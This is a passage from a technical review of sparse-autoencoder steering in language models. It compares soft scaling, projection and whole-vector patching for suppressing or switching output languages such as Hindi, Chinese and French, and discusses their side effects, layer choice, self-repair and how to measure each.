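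The loss of fidelity can be avoided. When Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples but told GLM-Z1 to answer in the language of the problem, accuracy was 74.62% and fidelity 97.02%, compared with 70.76% and 94.53% for the original prompt. In two runs with different random seeds, joint accuracy rose from 70.44% to 72.49% in one and fell from 73.78% to 72.04% in the other, so the instruction made up for the loss but didn't reliably beat the original prompt.

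None of this overturns the 2025 results, as Punglia and colleagues acknowledge. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strengths separately for each language, with a score that rewarded fidelity, whereas Punglia and colleagues used the same settings for every language. Qwen2.5-7B also began with a fidelity of 79.75% in the first study and 99.82% in the second, where it could hardly rise. Switching to English can't easily explain this model's original accuracy gain, because fidelity rose too, by 4.69 points. The way the strengths were chosen casts more doubt on that gain than language switching does. A convincing test would choose the strengths on one set of questions and report joint accuracy on another.

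### Removing one or two features

Both of these studies edited eleven languages at once, whereas Wong and colleagues removed one at a time, using SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. For each language and layer, they projected out the directions of the top two features that *LangFIR* had found and measured the change in cross-entropy loss on text in that language and in others. Loss rose substantially on the removed language and hardly at all on the others. The effect was generally larger in later layers. Deng and colleagues, who chose features in a different way, describe the same pattern in their earlier study of language-specific features.

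Projecting out the Portuguese features barely changed the loss on German, so in this model either the overlap was small or the later layers didn't depend on it. This makes it less of a concern that projection also changes tokens on which the feature is inactive.

English was the exception. Removing its features had almost no effect on any language, including English, in most layers. This fits their suggestion that English is mixed up with general concepts, and it means this projection can't be used to suppress English.

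The results also fit those of Punglia and colleagues, though the two may seem to conflict. Removing two directions out of 4,096 surely leaves enough information for a new probe to recognise Portuguese, yet the model becomes worse at predicting it. This would make sense if the later layers rely on particular directions and, unlike a new probe, can't learn to use others. But we can't tell from a rise in loss whether the model has trouble processing Portuguese or has only become less likely to write it.

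### Subtracting Chinese before an unwanted switch

When a model answers a question in Thai or Arabic, a few Chinese characters sometimes appear in the middle of the answer. Deng and colleagues found this in all the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models they tested, using prompts that called for an answer without any Chinese. The Chinese feature's value rose over the tokens leading up to the switch. To test whether the feature helped cause the switch, they subtracted λd from the final-layer vector of the token just before the first Chinese one.

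Fewer answers switched to Chinese as λ increased. Subtracting an English feature had little effect, so disturbing the vector or generating the answer again doesn't by itself explain the result. However, this is a fixed subtraction, not a true projection like the edit Wong and colleagues used.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's report accompanying a public set of SAEs for seven Qwen models, presents the same experiment with the same formula. It cites *SASFT* for the method and repeats its fine-tuning results for the Qwen models, so it isn't an independent replication. It adds one example, in which a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt and stopped when the researchers suppressed a highly active Chinese feature. The report also tests whether adding a feature causes a problem and subtracting it reduces the problem, but it does this for a repetition feature rather than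 a language feature. The closest reverse test for languages is by Chou and colleagues, who raised a feature's activation to make a model continue English prompts in Chinese.

The position of Deng and colleagues' edit limits what it can reveal. As with Wang and Koehn's edit at the last layer, no later block can respond to it. Rescaling aside, it changes the score of a possible next token from u·h, where u is that token's fixed vector, to

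$$u\cdot h - \lambda\,(u\cdot d)$$

Projecting out the Chinese feature applies a fixed penalty to every token whose vector points along it. The experiment shows that the feature favours Chinese tokens, but not what made its activation rise. The method also requires knowing where the model will switch languages, which Deng and colleagues knew because they had already seen the answer. A deployed system would have to predict the switch or apply the penalty at every token position.

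Deng and colleagues think that the subtraction has to be large because earlier layers represent Chinese too, and that large edits or edits to many layers could harm other abilities. They therefore turned to training. *SASFT* is ordinary fine-tuning with an extra penalty whenever a Chinese feature rises above a set level α on text in another language:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(f(x) - \alpha\big)$$

Here f is the encoder's value before ReLU. In 23 of 30 comparisons across five models, the method cut unwanted switching to Chinese, Russian or Korean by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Switching was rare to start with, affecting 0.05% to 3.45% of answers. On other tests, some scores rose by a few points and others fell by a few points.

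The choice of α also matters for projection. Deng and colleagues normally set it to the feature's average value on the language of the text, which can be below zero. Setting it to zero usually worked worse. In one case with Gemma 2 2B, using zero raised the rate of switching to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%, while using the average lowered it to 0.22%. In these models, a feature unrelated to the text doesn't always have a normal level of zero. This favours the centred form of projection, with the centre at the average for the language you want to keep.

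## Does the model lose the language, or only stop writing it?

"Removing Hindi" from a model could mean three things. The model may stop writing Hindi, it may stop understanding Hindi, or its activations may stop containing information about Hindi. Each outcome needs its own test, with the edit switched on throughout:

| Possible loss | Test | Sign of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Ask in English for an answer in Hindi | Few answers are in fluent Hindi |
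| Understanding | Ask in Hindi for an answer in English, or for the letter of an option | Accuracy falls towards guessing, but not on the same questions in English |
| Information | Train a new probe on the edited activations, or try to bring Hindi back | The probe does no better than guessing, and nothing brings Hindi back |

The first two rows are translation tasks. A model that has only stopped writing Hindi will fail to translate English into Hindi but can still translate Hindi into English.

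The third row is the hardest to establish. New probes could still identify the language almost perfectly after Punglia and colleagues' projections, so those edits didn't remove the information that a text is Hindi. Steering can't erase vocabulary or grammar, because these are stored in the weights, which it doesn't change. For methods that do change the weights, one check is to compare the model with another that was never trained on the material, but retraining a large model from scratch is impractical. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) instead tests whether the supposedly removed features can be restored in the model's activations. Switching off a steering edit would restore everything, so a fair version of this test would leave the edit on and try to recover the language another way, such as by putting Hindi examples in the prompt.

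### Suppressing one French feature

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French intact. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was also unaffected. The researchers conclude that such edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

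The abstract gives no scores, and it doesn't specify the formula, the layer or the tokens edited. How surprising the result is depends on all three:

- If the edit scaled the feature to zero, the MMLU result was almost guaranteed. The questions are in English, where a French feature should be inactive, so the edit would change nothing. With projection, an intact score would be more informative.
- If the edit was in a late layer, the model had probably finished most of its work on the question by then.
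- If the edit applied only to generated tokens, it never touched the French the model was reading.

If the model still understood French input when the edit was applied to that input in an early or middle layer, that would show most clearly that it can understand French without the feature.

The researchers also call the ability to understand French and the tendency to write it "mechanistically decoupled". Before concluding that two abilities are separate, neurologists usually want evidence in both directions, such as some patients who can write but not read and others who can read but not write. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, looked for both patterns in small language models and found that common scoring methods rule one out. Suppose a model passes comprehension if it gives the right word a higher probability than a wrong one, and passes production if the right word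 is its most likely next token. The most likely word is always more likely than the wrong one, so no model can pass production and fail comprehension. Both scores also depend on the probability of the right word, so they rise and fall together.

The French result goes in the direction that remains possible. But it could also appear if production were the harder test, because a French word has to score higher than every English alternative before the model writes it. Asking questions in French and requiring English answers avoids some of these problems, because the two tests then score different words.

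Qian and Scherrer had much less success with language features in Gemma 3 4B. They tried to switch translations into English by removing features of the original output language, adding English ones, or both, using three to seven hand-checked features per layer. Patching in the whole vector from a run with English output put 76% to 97% of translations into English. With the feature edits, the share stayed at 0% to 5%, as in the unedited model, even with up to 100 features or four times the strength.

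Editing the features may have failed to switch the output because they covered too little of the direction between the languages. At layer 13, the best combination of 50 features accounted for about 80% of the direction that separates English output from the other language. At layer 15, where patches were starting to work, the best combination accounted for only 48%. But 50 features accounted for over 90% of the direction between closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, and editing them didn't switch the output either. Even whole-vector patches switched only 6% to 7% of those outputs.

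The position of the edit probably matters too. Qian and Scherrer edited one token in one layer, so the model could still get the requested language from the rest of the prompt. They also needed the model to switch to a particular language, which is harder than making it stop writing French. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the success with one French feature may not carry over to an edit at a single token.

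### What a rise in loss can show

When Deng and colleagues projected out a language's top two features, loss rose mainly on text in that language, and Wong and colleagues later found the same pattern. The size of the increase varied widely between layers.

These changes appear in plots rather than as listed values. For French features in Gemma 2 2B, the plot's scale runs up to 8, and a rise of 3 in loss multiplies perplexity by about 20. Loss on Japanese barely changed in any layer. Loss on Spanish rose substantially in some layers because, in six of them, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

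Deng and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of ability in the language, although the total alone can't rule out that the model is only less likely to write it. To tell these apart, split the loss for a Hindi token t into two parts:

$$-\log p(t) = -\log P(\text{Hindi}) \;-\; \log p(t \mid \text{Hindi})$$

Loss on Hindi text has two parts. The first is −ln P(Hindi), where P(Hindi) is the total probability of all Hindi tokens, and it rises when the model becomes less likely to write Hindi. The second rises when the model gets worse at choosing the right Hindi word. If an edit cuts P(Hindi) from nearly 1 to 0.05, loss rises by about 3 even if the model chooses among Hindi words as well as before. Deng and colleagues report only the total loss. The parts would be easy to separate for Hindi written in Devanagari, its usual script, but harder for French, which shares many tokens with English.

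Even the second part doesn't fully measure comprehension, because a model could understand a Hindi question perfectly and still be bad at predicting the next word in it.

Deng and colleagues also found what they call synergy between some features. In some layers, removing both French features raised French loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. They found this effect only in the language the features belonged to.

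It doesn't require any special interaction between the features. Suppose the model is choosing between a French and an English word, the French one leads by 4 in raw score, and removing either feature cuts that lead by 3:

| Features removed | French lead | Probability of French | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% | 0 |
| One | 1 | 73% | 0.30 |
| Both | −2 | 12% | 2.11 |

The two features have strictly additive effects on the score, but removing both raises the loss by more than three times the sum of the increases from removing each alone. Small reductions in the lead would add up almost exactly, which may be why Deng and colleagues saw no synergy in Japanese.

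Either way, testing features one at a time can be misleading. In the example, a model that always picks the most likely word would keep writing French after losing either feature alone, but switch to English after losing both. Raghav's one-at-a-time check could therefore discard features that matter in combination.

### Why did the Hindi output break?

In *the messy middle*, Raghav describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote less Devanagari but repeated itself and produced "broken, nonsensical text". He takes this as proof that language features are too entangled to remove.

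The post gives no numbers and describes no test of whether the model still understood Hindi. Less Devanagari doesn't necessarily mean less Hindi, since people also write Hindi in the Roman alphabet, as Raghav points out. He didn't compare soft scaling, patching and projection. He used an automatic steering tool that he assumes scales features, though he says he may be wrong.

The tool was Auto Steer, from the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Goodfire's *Auto Steer* documentation, it takes a description of the desired behaviour, generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and chooses a target value for each. If it sets the activation to a fixed value v, the edit is

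$$h' = h + (v - z)\,d$$

Unlike soft scaling, this can change tokens on which the feature was inactive. The tool may have raised some features as well as lowering others, so the experiment may have done more than suppress Hindi.

Auto Steer can break a model's output without changing its language. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 14 goals, such as being funnier, more concise or more empathetic. They gave the model 171 MMLU questions and had GPT-4o mini rate the coherence of its reasoning out of 5. Accuracy was 66% when the prompt asked for the style and 46% with Auto Steer, while coherence fell from 4.62 to 2.24. The drops were smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, from 87% to 73% in accuracy and from 4.94 to 3.89 in coherence.

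The damage also depended on the goal. The 8B model's accuracy was 61% when it was steered to be concise but only 25% when it was steered to be educational. Sprejer and colleagues didn't vary the steering strength, so they can't tell whether the steering was too strong or the features were poorly chosen. Still, if steering Llama toward humour with this tool can make it incoherent, incoherence after steering it away from Hindi is weak evidence about how languages are related inside the model.

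The features may also not have been specific to Hindi. Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chat conversations. If that collection contained little Hindi, the SAE may not have learned a clean Hindi feature, and the tool would have had to use features that also serve other purposes.

### Grammar that languages share

Some of those other purposes could be grammatical. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and the multilingual model Aya 23 8B. For concepts such as gender, number and tense, they trained a probe in each language and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical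 gender.

They then removed features and measured the probes' accuracy again. Removing the features that mattered in at least two languages lowered average accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore relied mainly on grammar features that several languages share.

A search for Hindi features could easily pick up one of these. Hindi adjectives and many verb forms change with gender, and English marks gender much less, so a general gender feature would probably be much more active on Hindi than on English. Raghav's search compares these two languages, and a labelling model might well label the feature something like "Hindi verb endings". Turning it down could make the model write Hindi with the wrong endings and cause similar errors in French and Spanish. Raghav's planned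 check on Bengali would miss the problem, because Bengali has no grammatical gender.

That prediction still needs testing on generated text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features that strongly affected a probe had much less effect on the model's writing. They still changed the gender, number or tense of many translations by setting a single shared feature to a high value, and other grammatical properties rarely changed. Extreme values often produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. This resembles Raghav's result, though these edits targeted grammar.

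Shared grammar differs from the entanglement Raghav has in mind. If Hindi and French use the same gender feature, whatever makes the model write Hindi must be at least partly separate from that feature. Sharing makes it easier to choose the wrong feature, though it may also make removing the right one safer.

### Is there any case for entanglement?

Other experiments suggest that changing a model's output language doesn't always break the model. Chou and colleagues switched Gemma 2 9B from English to other languages by shifting one feature. Deng and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B, the model Raghav used, to continue a text in a different language about 90% of the time on average. They added a steering vector in three consecutive layers, but only at tokens where the original language's features were active. They measured success by the language of the output, so some of those continuations may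 have been poor.

Both of these methods gave the model another language to write in. If you only suppress Hindi, the prompt may still require Hindi while every suitable word has become less likely. The model might then produce punctuation, numbers, stray English and words it has already used, which could look a lot like Raghav's broken text. It might still process the question correctly but have no good way to answer it. Asking for the answer in English would test this, because the edit would no longer conflict with the instruction.

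Some evidence points towards entanglement. When researchers suppressed Hindi features in Llama 3.2 1B, they also damaged other languages. But that edit subtracted a fixed amount at every token, which could explain much of the damage.

The broken output therefore seems more likely to come from an excessive edit or a poor choice of features than from the model being unable to do without the language. Entanglement could still be real for Hindi in Llama 3.1 8B. Showing this would require the output to break at every strength that suppresses Hindi, even with well-tested features and English available as a replacement.

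## What decides how much unrelated behaviour changes?

An excessive edit or a badly chosen feature can break a model's Hindi, and either can also change answers that have nothing to do with Hindi. The layer and the tokens matter too. Take any quantity φ that a later layer computes, such as the activation of a weather feature. A small edit h′ = h + cd changes it by about

$$\Delta\varphi \approx c\,(\nabla\varphi\cdot d)$$

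where ∇φ points in the direction in which φ rises fastest. The side effect depends on the size of the edit and on how strongly later layers respond to movement along d. Scaling, one-feature patching and projection therefore differ in their side effects only because they set c differently. Whole-vector patching moves the vector in many directions at once, so it can disturb more.

### Choosing the layer

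Researchers usually pick a layer by trying many of them or by a rule of thumb such as "middle to late". *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a rule that needs no steering experiments. For each of 21 languages, take the average vector at a layer and subtract the average for the other 20. Then calculate the correlation between every pair of these contrast vectors, and find the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. The share that belongs to the largest one is

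$$f = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The paper calls f "multilinguality" and 1 − f "separability", and recommends layers where both are close to 0.5. Its reasoning is that languages at these layers share enough structure for the model to stay fluent after the edit, but differ enough for the edit to work.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this rule points to layers 13 to 15. To test it, the researchers asked the model in one language to translate an English sentence, and steered the output into another language. They trained one set of SAEs on 21 languages and another on English alone. With both sets, they added the difference between the target language's average feature activations and those of the other languages.

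| Layer | 21-language SAE: right language (%) | 21-language SAE: COMET | English SAE: right language (%) | English SAE: COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.2 | 39.8 | 68.8 | 36.6 |
| 13 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| 15 | 57.0 | 73.3 | 60.9 | 71.6 |
| 19 | 24.1 | 68.7 | 21.3 | 62.8 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 0.6 | 31.9 |

Layer 15 gives the best compromise. Layer 6 changes the language better with the English SAE, and in a summarising test it did so best with both SAEs, but its translations are poor.

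The table covers only five layers, so it can't show whether layer 15 is better than 16 or 17. The researchers also used the same strength at every layer, which may have been too high for layer 6. In Gemma 2 9B, the rule gives layers 14 and 23. Layer 14 did well, but at layer 23 only 24% of translations were in the right language. With the public Gemma Scope SAEs, layer 32 beat layer 23 on all three translation measures.

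The explanation for the rule is also doubtful. Each contrast vector is one language's average minus the average of the rest, so the 21 vectors add up to zero when weighted by the amount of text, and they can't all point the same way. A high f means the languages are spread mainly along one axis, perhaps with European languages at one end and Asian ones at the other. That isn't the same as shared structure, so if the rule picks good layers, the reason may be different.

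The choice of SAE mattered more than the layer. With Llama Scope, at most 2.4% of translations were in the right language at any layer. *Multilingual Steering by Design* attributes this partly to its mostly English training data, but the SAEs trained only on English Wikipedia worked well, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

Of the three methods, whole-vector patching probably depends most on the layer, because the layer determines what else the donor's vector contains. In Llama 2, for example, patches from layer 17 onwards changed the word as well as the language.

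### Editing several layers at once

An edit at layer 6 changes the input to layer 12, so edits at the two layers aren't independent. If the Hindi component passes between layers unchanged, scaling it to 0.4 at three layers leaves 0.4³, or 6.4%, of it. Someone who sets the scaling factor to 0.4 would then make a much stronger edit than intended.

Unlike soft scaling, projection doesn't compound when it is applied at several layers. After the first projection removes the component, the next removes only what the layers in between have added. In whole-vector patching, each patch overwrites the previous one at the same token, so an earlier patch matters only through what other tokens have already copied from it. Soft scaling is therefore the easiest of the three to apply too strongly by accident.

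Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured how such edits combine. They replaced the vectors at several layers with SAE reconstructions and compared the rise in loss with the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone:

$$\text{overinteraction} = \Delta_{\text{all layers}} - \sum_{\ell}\Delta_{\ell}$$

With ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the joint damage was much less than the sum of the damage from each layer alone. One plausible reason is that the SAEs at different layers lose some of the same information, which the model can lose only once. But when Deng and colleagues removed two French features within one layer, the joint damage exceeded the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Tests of single edits can therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of combining them.

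To reduce the overlap, Poduval and colleagues predict each selected layer's vector from the previous selected layer's and train the SAE only on the remainder:

$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + b)$$

A simple regression fits the matrix A and vector b to predict the later vector from the earlier reconstruction. During an edit, the method subtracts this prediction from the later vector so that the later SAE doesn't process the same change again.

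In Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers with ordinary SAEs raised loss by 1.59 to 2.37, while using the new SAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. Even a rise of 0.74 more than doubles perplexity.

These experiments replaced whole vectors rather than editing language features. The closest test to suppressing Hindi was in Pythia, and it measured how well edits removed one attribute of a text without losing another. The new SAEs usually did worse at this than ordinary SAEs. With 160 active features per layer and edits in all four layers, the new SAEs scored −0.124 and ordinary SAEs scored −0.013 (higher is better). The new SAEs may make combined edits more predictable without making them more selective.

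### How long should an edit last?

Steering at a fixed strength on every new token keeps making the same words more likely, and the model may eventually repeat just one of them. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, saw this when adding a reasoning feature to Gemma 2 2B on maths problems. At a strength of 600, the model wrote "Since Since Since". A strength of 200 preserved some accuracy but still wasn't ideal.

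Xie's solution was to make the push fade as the answer grows:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, α is the initial strength, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and 3.2 at the ninth. The method also rescales each edited vector to its original length.

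These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on two sets of maths word problems. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| One SAE feature with fading strength | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| The word "to" added to the prompt | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| The word "First" added to the prompt | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 69.7 | 80.6 |

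The best value of k was 3 on GSM8K and 4 on SVAMP, and slower fading gave worse results. Steering more than doubled the GSM8K score, but adding one word to the prompt did about as well. The feature probably helped mainly by changing how the answer began, and the model could then continue from its own words.

A fading push might therefore be enough to start an answer in English, since the English already written would make more English likely. It seems less suitable for suppressing Hindi throughout a long answer to a Hindi question, because the question stays in the model's context and the model could return to Hindi as the push weakens.

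Soft scaling partly adjusts itself, because if the answer switches to English, the Hindi feature becomes inactive and the edit stops. Projection keeps removing overlap with other features at every token, so its side effects can build up most in a long answer. A patch at one prompt token makes a single edit, although later tokens can still draw on the patched vector.

### Features that respond to the wrong things

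Even a well-timed edit changes unrelated behaviour if the feature isn't what its label suggests. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Llama Scope features in Llama 3.1 8B and could steer the model with many of them, including a coffee feature that also worked on German and Japanese text. But a feature at layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". It seems to respond to the letters "coff".

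The steering coefficient is added to 1, so a coefficient of −20 multiplies a feature's activation by −19. With that setting, a sentence about a funeral used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, whose label refers to hazards and influential experiences, was active on exposure in photography. Multiplying its activation by −9 removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

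Labels are also unreliable for telling similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features with coffee-related labels. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label, but the feature with that label was the most active one on only two of the five lists. One feature, labelled as being about wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

The study uses hand-picked examples, so it gives no error rate, but it does show that a mathematically precise edit can affect the wrong words. A supposed Hindi feature might respond to Devanagari characters, which Marathi and Nepali also use.

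Xie's lists of active features give a more direct reason to worry about Hindi. They show the five most active features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B when a prompt asks for an answer in one of ten languages. Two of the five for Hindi, features 31 and 6098, also appear for Bengali and for no other language. The other three appear for several languages. Hindi therefore had no feature of its own in the top five, while Bengali had one. With fewer than 30 examples per language, this is only suggestive, but turning down feature 31 or 6098 to suppress Hindi could easily affect Bengali.

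Some features are active almost everywhere. Ronge and colleagues found one labelled as relating to climate change that was active on nearly 97% of tokens. Others are extremely active on the special marker that opens every text. A layer 20 feature for monetary values reaches an activation of 156 there, so scaling it to zero would greatly change a vector that every later token can attend to.

The opening marker may also explain one of their puzzling results. Multiplying the activation of the layer 18 coffee feature by 3 made the model continue "My favorite drink is" with coffee. The prompt doesn't mention coffee, and multiplication can't switch on an inactive feature. But this feature is about as active on the opening marker as on coffee-related text, so the edit may have worked by amplifying it there. Leaving the first position unedited would avoid this kind of unintended effect.

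Choosing the wrong feature probably does the most harm with projection, because projection also changes activations at tokens where the feature is inactive. Whole-vector patching doesn't use feature labels, so it avoids this problem.

### When later layers undo the edit

A model can sometimes compensate for an edit. If you remove a component that helps it write Hindi, later layers may respond by contributing more Hindi themselves. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Suppose, in a made-up case, that the edit by itself would lower a Hindi word's lead over an English one by 4, and later layers restore 2.5 of that. The lead falls by only 1.5, and the repaired share is

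$$1-\frac{\text{total effect}}{\text{direct effect}} = 1-\frac{1.5}{4} = 62.5\%$$

Self-repair can make side effects worse because it weakens the effect you want without necessarily weakening the others. To get the full drop of 4, you would have to use a stronger edit. Other behaviour that depends on the same direction may have no backup, so nothing would reduce the stronger edit's effect on it.

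One simple form of compensation comes from the rescaling at the start of each block. Suppose the Hindi component makes up a tenth of the vector's squared length. Multiplying it by 0.4 cuts it by 60%, but rescaling then enlarges the whole vector, so the cut is only 58% in the next block's input. If Hindi made up nearly the whole vector, as in the earlier two-number example, rescaling would undo most of the cut. Rescaling can't restore a component that projection has set to zero.

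Later layers can still write a removed component back, and they probably have the most to compensate for when it is removed completely. A whole-vector patch replaces the Hindi state with a normal English one, so later layers may have less to compensate for.

After an edit in a late layer, fewer layers remain that can correct for it. This fits the finding by Wong and colleagues that projecting out a language generally does more damage in later layers. But late edits aren't always stronger. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, adding a language at layer 25 of Llama hardly worked.

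Neither experiment separates the edit's direct effect from the later layers' response to it. One way to separate them is to run the edited model twice, first with the later layers' outputs held at their unedited values and then with those outputs free to change. Without this comparison, the size of self-repair in language steering remains unknown.

### What does steering cost on harmless prompts?

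In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature to make a model decline harmful requests, and the model's benchmark scores fell even on harmless inputs. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) cites this result as a reason to measure what else steering changes.

How much unrelated behaviour changes depends partly on the formula used for the edit. Setting a refusal feature to a fixed high value on every prompt also changes the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Multiplying the feature's activation has no effect where the feature is inactive. This avoids changing behaviour on harmless prompts that don't activate the feature, but it also fails to increase refusal of harmful requests that don't activate it.

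A more encouraging result from the same year came from Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Ronge and colleagues, they steered 29 features and found no significant loss on MMLU with coefficients between −5 and 5. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature could pass this test because steering it does very little. A useful test has to measure both the intended effect and the benchmark score at the same steering strength.

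Arad and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs steer well if you select the right features. This may explain some of the earlier failures, but it also means the person steering must know which features are safe to use.

### Measuring side effects and predicting them

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma 2 2B with individual SAE features and recorded what else changed. For each feature, they generated 896 short texts with steering and compared the average SAE activations with those for unsteered text. One feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its direction made the model write the digits of years, so a feature's effect on the output can differ from the text that activates it.

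They then measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes in feature activations, y, from a steering vector x:

$$y = xM + b$$

The vector b captures changes that tend to happen whichever direction they add, such as a rise in some very common features. To steer towards feature j, their method starts with the direction that the formula links to it and subtracts the one linked to these general changes:

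$$v = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

GPT-4o mini rated the results for relevance to the goal and for coherence. The score was the product of the two ratings, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. With each method at its best strength, the average score over nine goals was 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the SAE features' own directions and 0.22 for differences between average activations. On the goal of producing French, the scores were 0.32, 0.06 and 0.27 respectively.

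The targeted vectors clearly did better than the original SAE directions. But Chalnev and colleagues judged short continuations of "I think", not performance on unrelated tasks, and they steered only towards concepts and never tested suppression. Suppressing Hindi with a targeted vector would need its own test. It would also be a different edit from scaling or projection, because the vector points in a new direction.

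Duan asks whether it is possible to skip the steering and predict side effects from the SAE and its activations on ordinary text. The study covers 300 features in each of four models. To obtain something to predict, Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of various English texts and measured two properties:

- Stability is how similar the change in next-token scores is from one text to another.
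- Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold, usually divided by the size of the change in next-token scores.

The predictions used facts such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, which features tend to be active alongside it, and how strongly its direction would affect the next-token scores if no later layer changed its effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.63 for the raw collateral count and 0.45 for stability. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.40, and a second version of the stability measure was almost completely unpredictable.

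Duan then used the predictions to select features and tested them on new texts. In Llama, the 25 features predicted to be clean had collateral of 0.209 per unit of effect, a quarter less than the 0.281 for those predicted to be messy. Stability was about the same, at 0.220 for the features predicted to be clean and 0.212 for the others. Both figures are low, which means the effects of both groups varied considerably from text to text. Selecting features this way improved both measures in GPT-2 Small, only stability in Pythia-70M, and collateral only slightly in Gemma.

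The most useful predictor also varied between models. When Duan used a larger SAE for the same Llama model, side effects remained predictable, but the benefit of selecting features shifted from reducing collateral effects to improving stability. Anyone using this method with a new SAE would first have to steer some of its features to find out which predictors work.

The collateral measure also doesn't separate intended changes from unintended ones. If you steer towards Hindi at layer 16, the Hindi features at layer 20 should change, and the measure counts those changes as collateral. A feature could therefore appear to cause many unrelated changes just because it steers effectively.

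Duan tested only small, fixed additions, so the results apply less directly to the edits compared here. Projection moves the vector along the same line as an addition does, so a direction with many side effects per unit of movement should also have many under projection. For soft scaling, you would also need to know how often the feature is active on text you don't want to change.

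## How can the three methods be compared fairly?

No published experiment seems to have compared soft scaling, patching and projection on the same model, feature and prompts. A simple comparison could mislead, because a method may look more effective or more harmful only because its edit was larger.

The closest thing to a direct comparison shows how much the size of an edit can matter. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Llama model ten example translations from English to Spanish, shuffled so that the Spanish words no longer matched the English ones. They then tried to get the right translation of a new word by editing the activation at the last prompt token in one layer. One edit replaced this activation with the one from a run with correctly matched examples. Another added a steering vector built from 45 correct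 prompts. They measured these edits against a patch at that layer and every later one, which reproduces the correct run's answer.

The steering vector had 82% of the yardstick's effect, and the one-layer patch had none. But the steering vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two runs' vectors. When Shih and colleagues shrank it to that length, its effect fell to 2%, so neither edit worked at equal size.

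In Llama, the steering vector's effect depended on its direction, not just its length, since other directions of the same length had little or no useful effect. In a Qwen model changing present-tense verbs to past tense, three other directions (one of them from a different task) did slightly better than the steering vector, and a random one had about a third of its effect. Without those controls, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task. Shih and colleagues picked tasks and layers where steering worked well, and none of their edits used an SAE feature.

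### Three ways to equalise strength

Suppose a reference edit changes the vector at token t by r_t, and the edit you want to compare with it changes the vector by v_t. You can multiply the second edit by a number α to make the two equally strong, in at least three senses:

$$\text{same total size: } \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \lVert r_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert v_t\rVert^2}} \qquad \text{same size at each token: } \alpha_t = \frac{\lVert r_t\rVert}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

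$$\text{same output KL: choose } \alpha \text{ so that } D(P \parallel Q_\alpha) = D(P \parallel Q_{\text{ref}})$$

P and Q are again the next-token probabilities before and after an edit.

In a made-up text of two Hindi words and two English names, let the Hindi feature have an activation of 10 on the Hindi words and 0 on the names. Other features add 2 to the component along d everywhere. The table shows c, the distance each edit moves the vector along d:

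| Edit | Hindi word | Hindi word | English name | English name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling to zero | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | −12 | −12 | −2 | −2 |
| Projection, same total size as scaling | −9.9 | −9.9 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Projection, same size at each token as scaling | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is identical to the first, so matching at each token would almost guarantee a tie between scaling and projection. This control makes more sense for comparing edits that point in different directions, such as a whole-vector patch and a one-feature patch.

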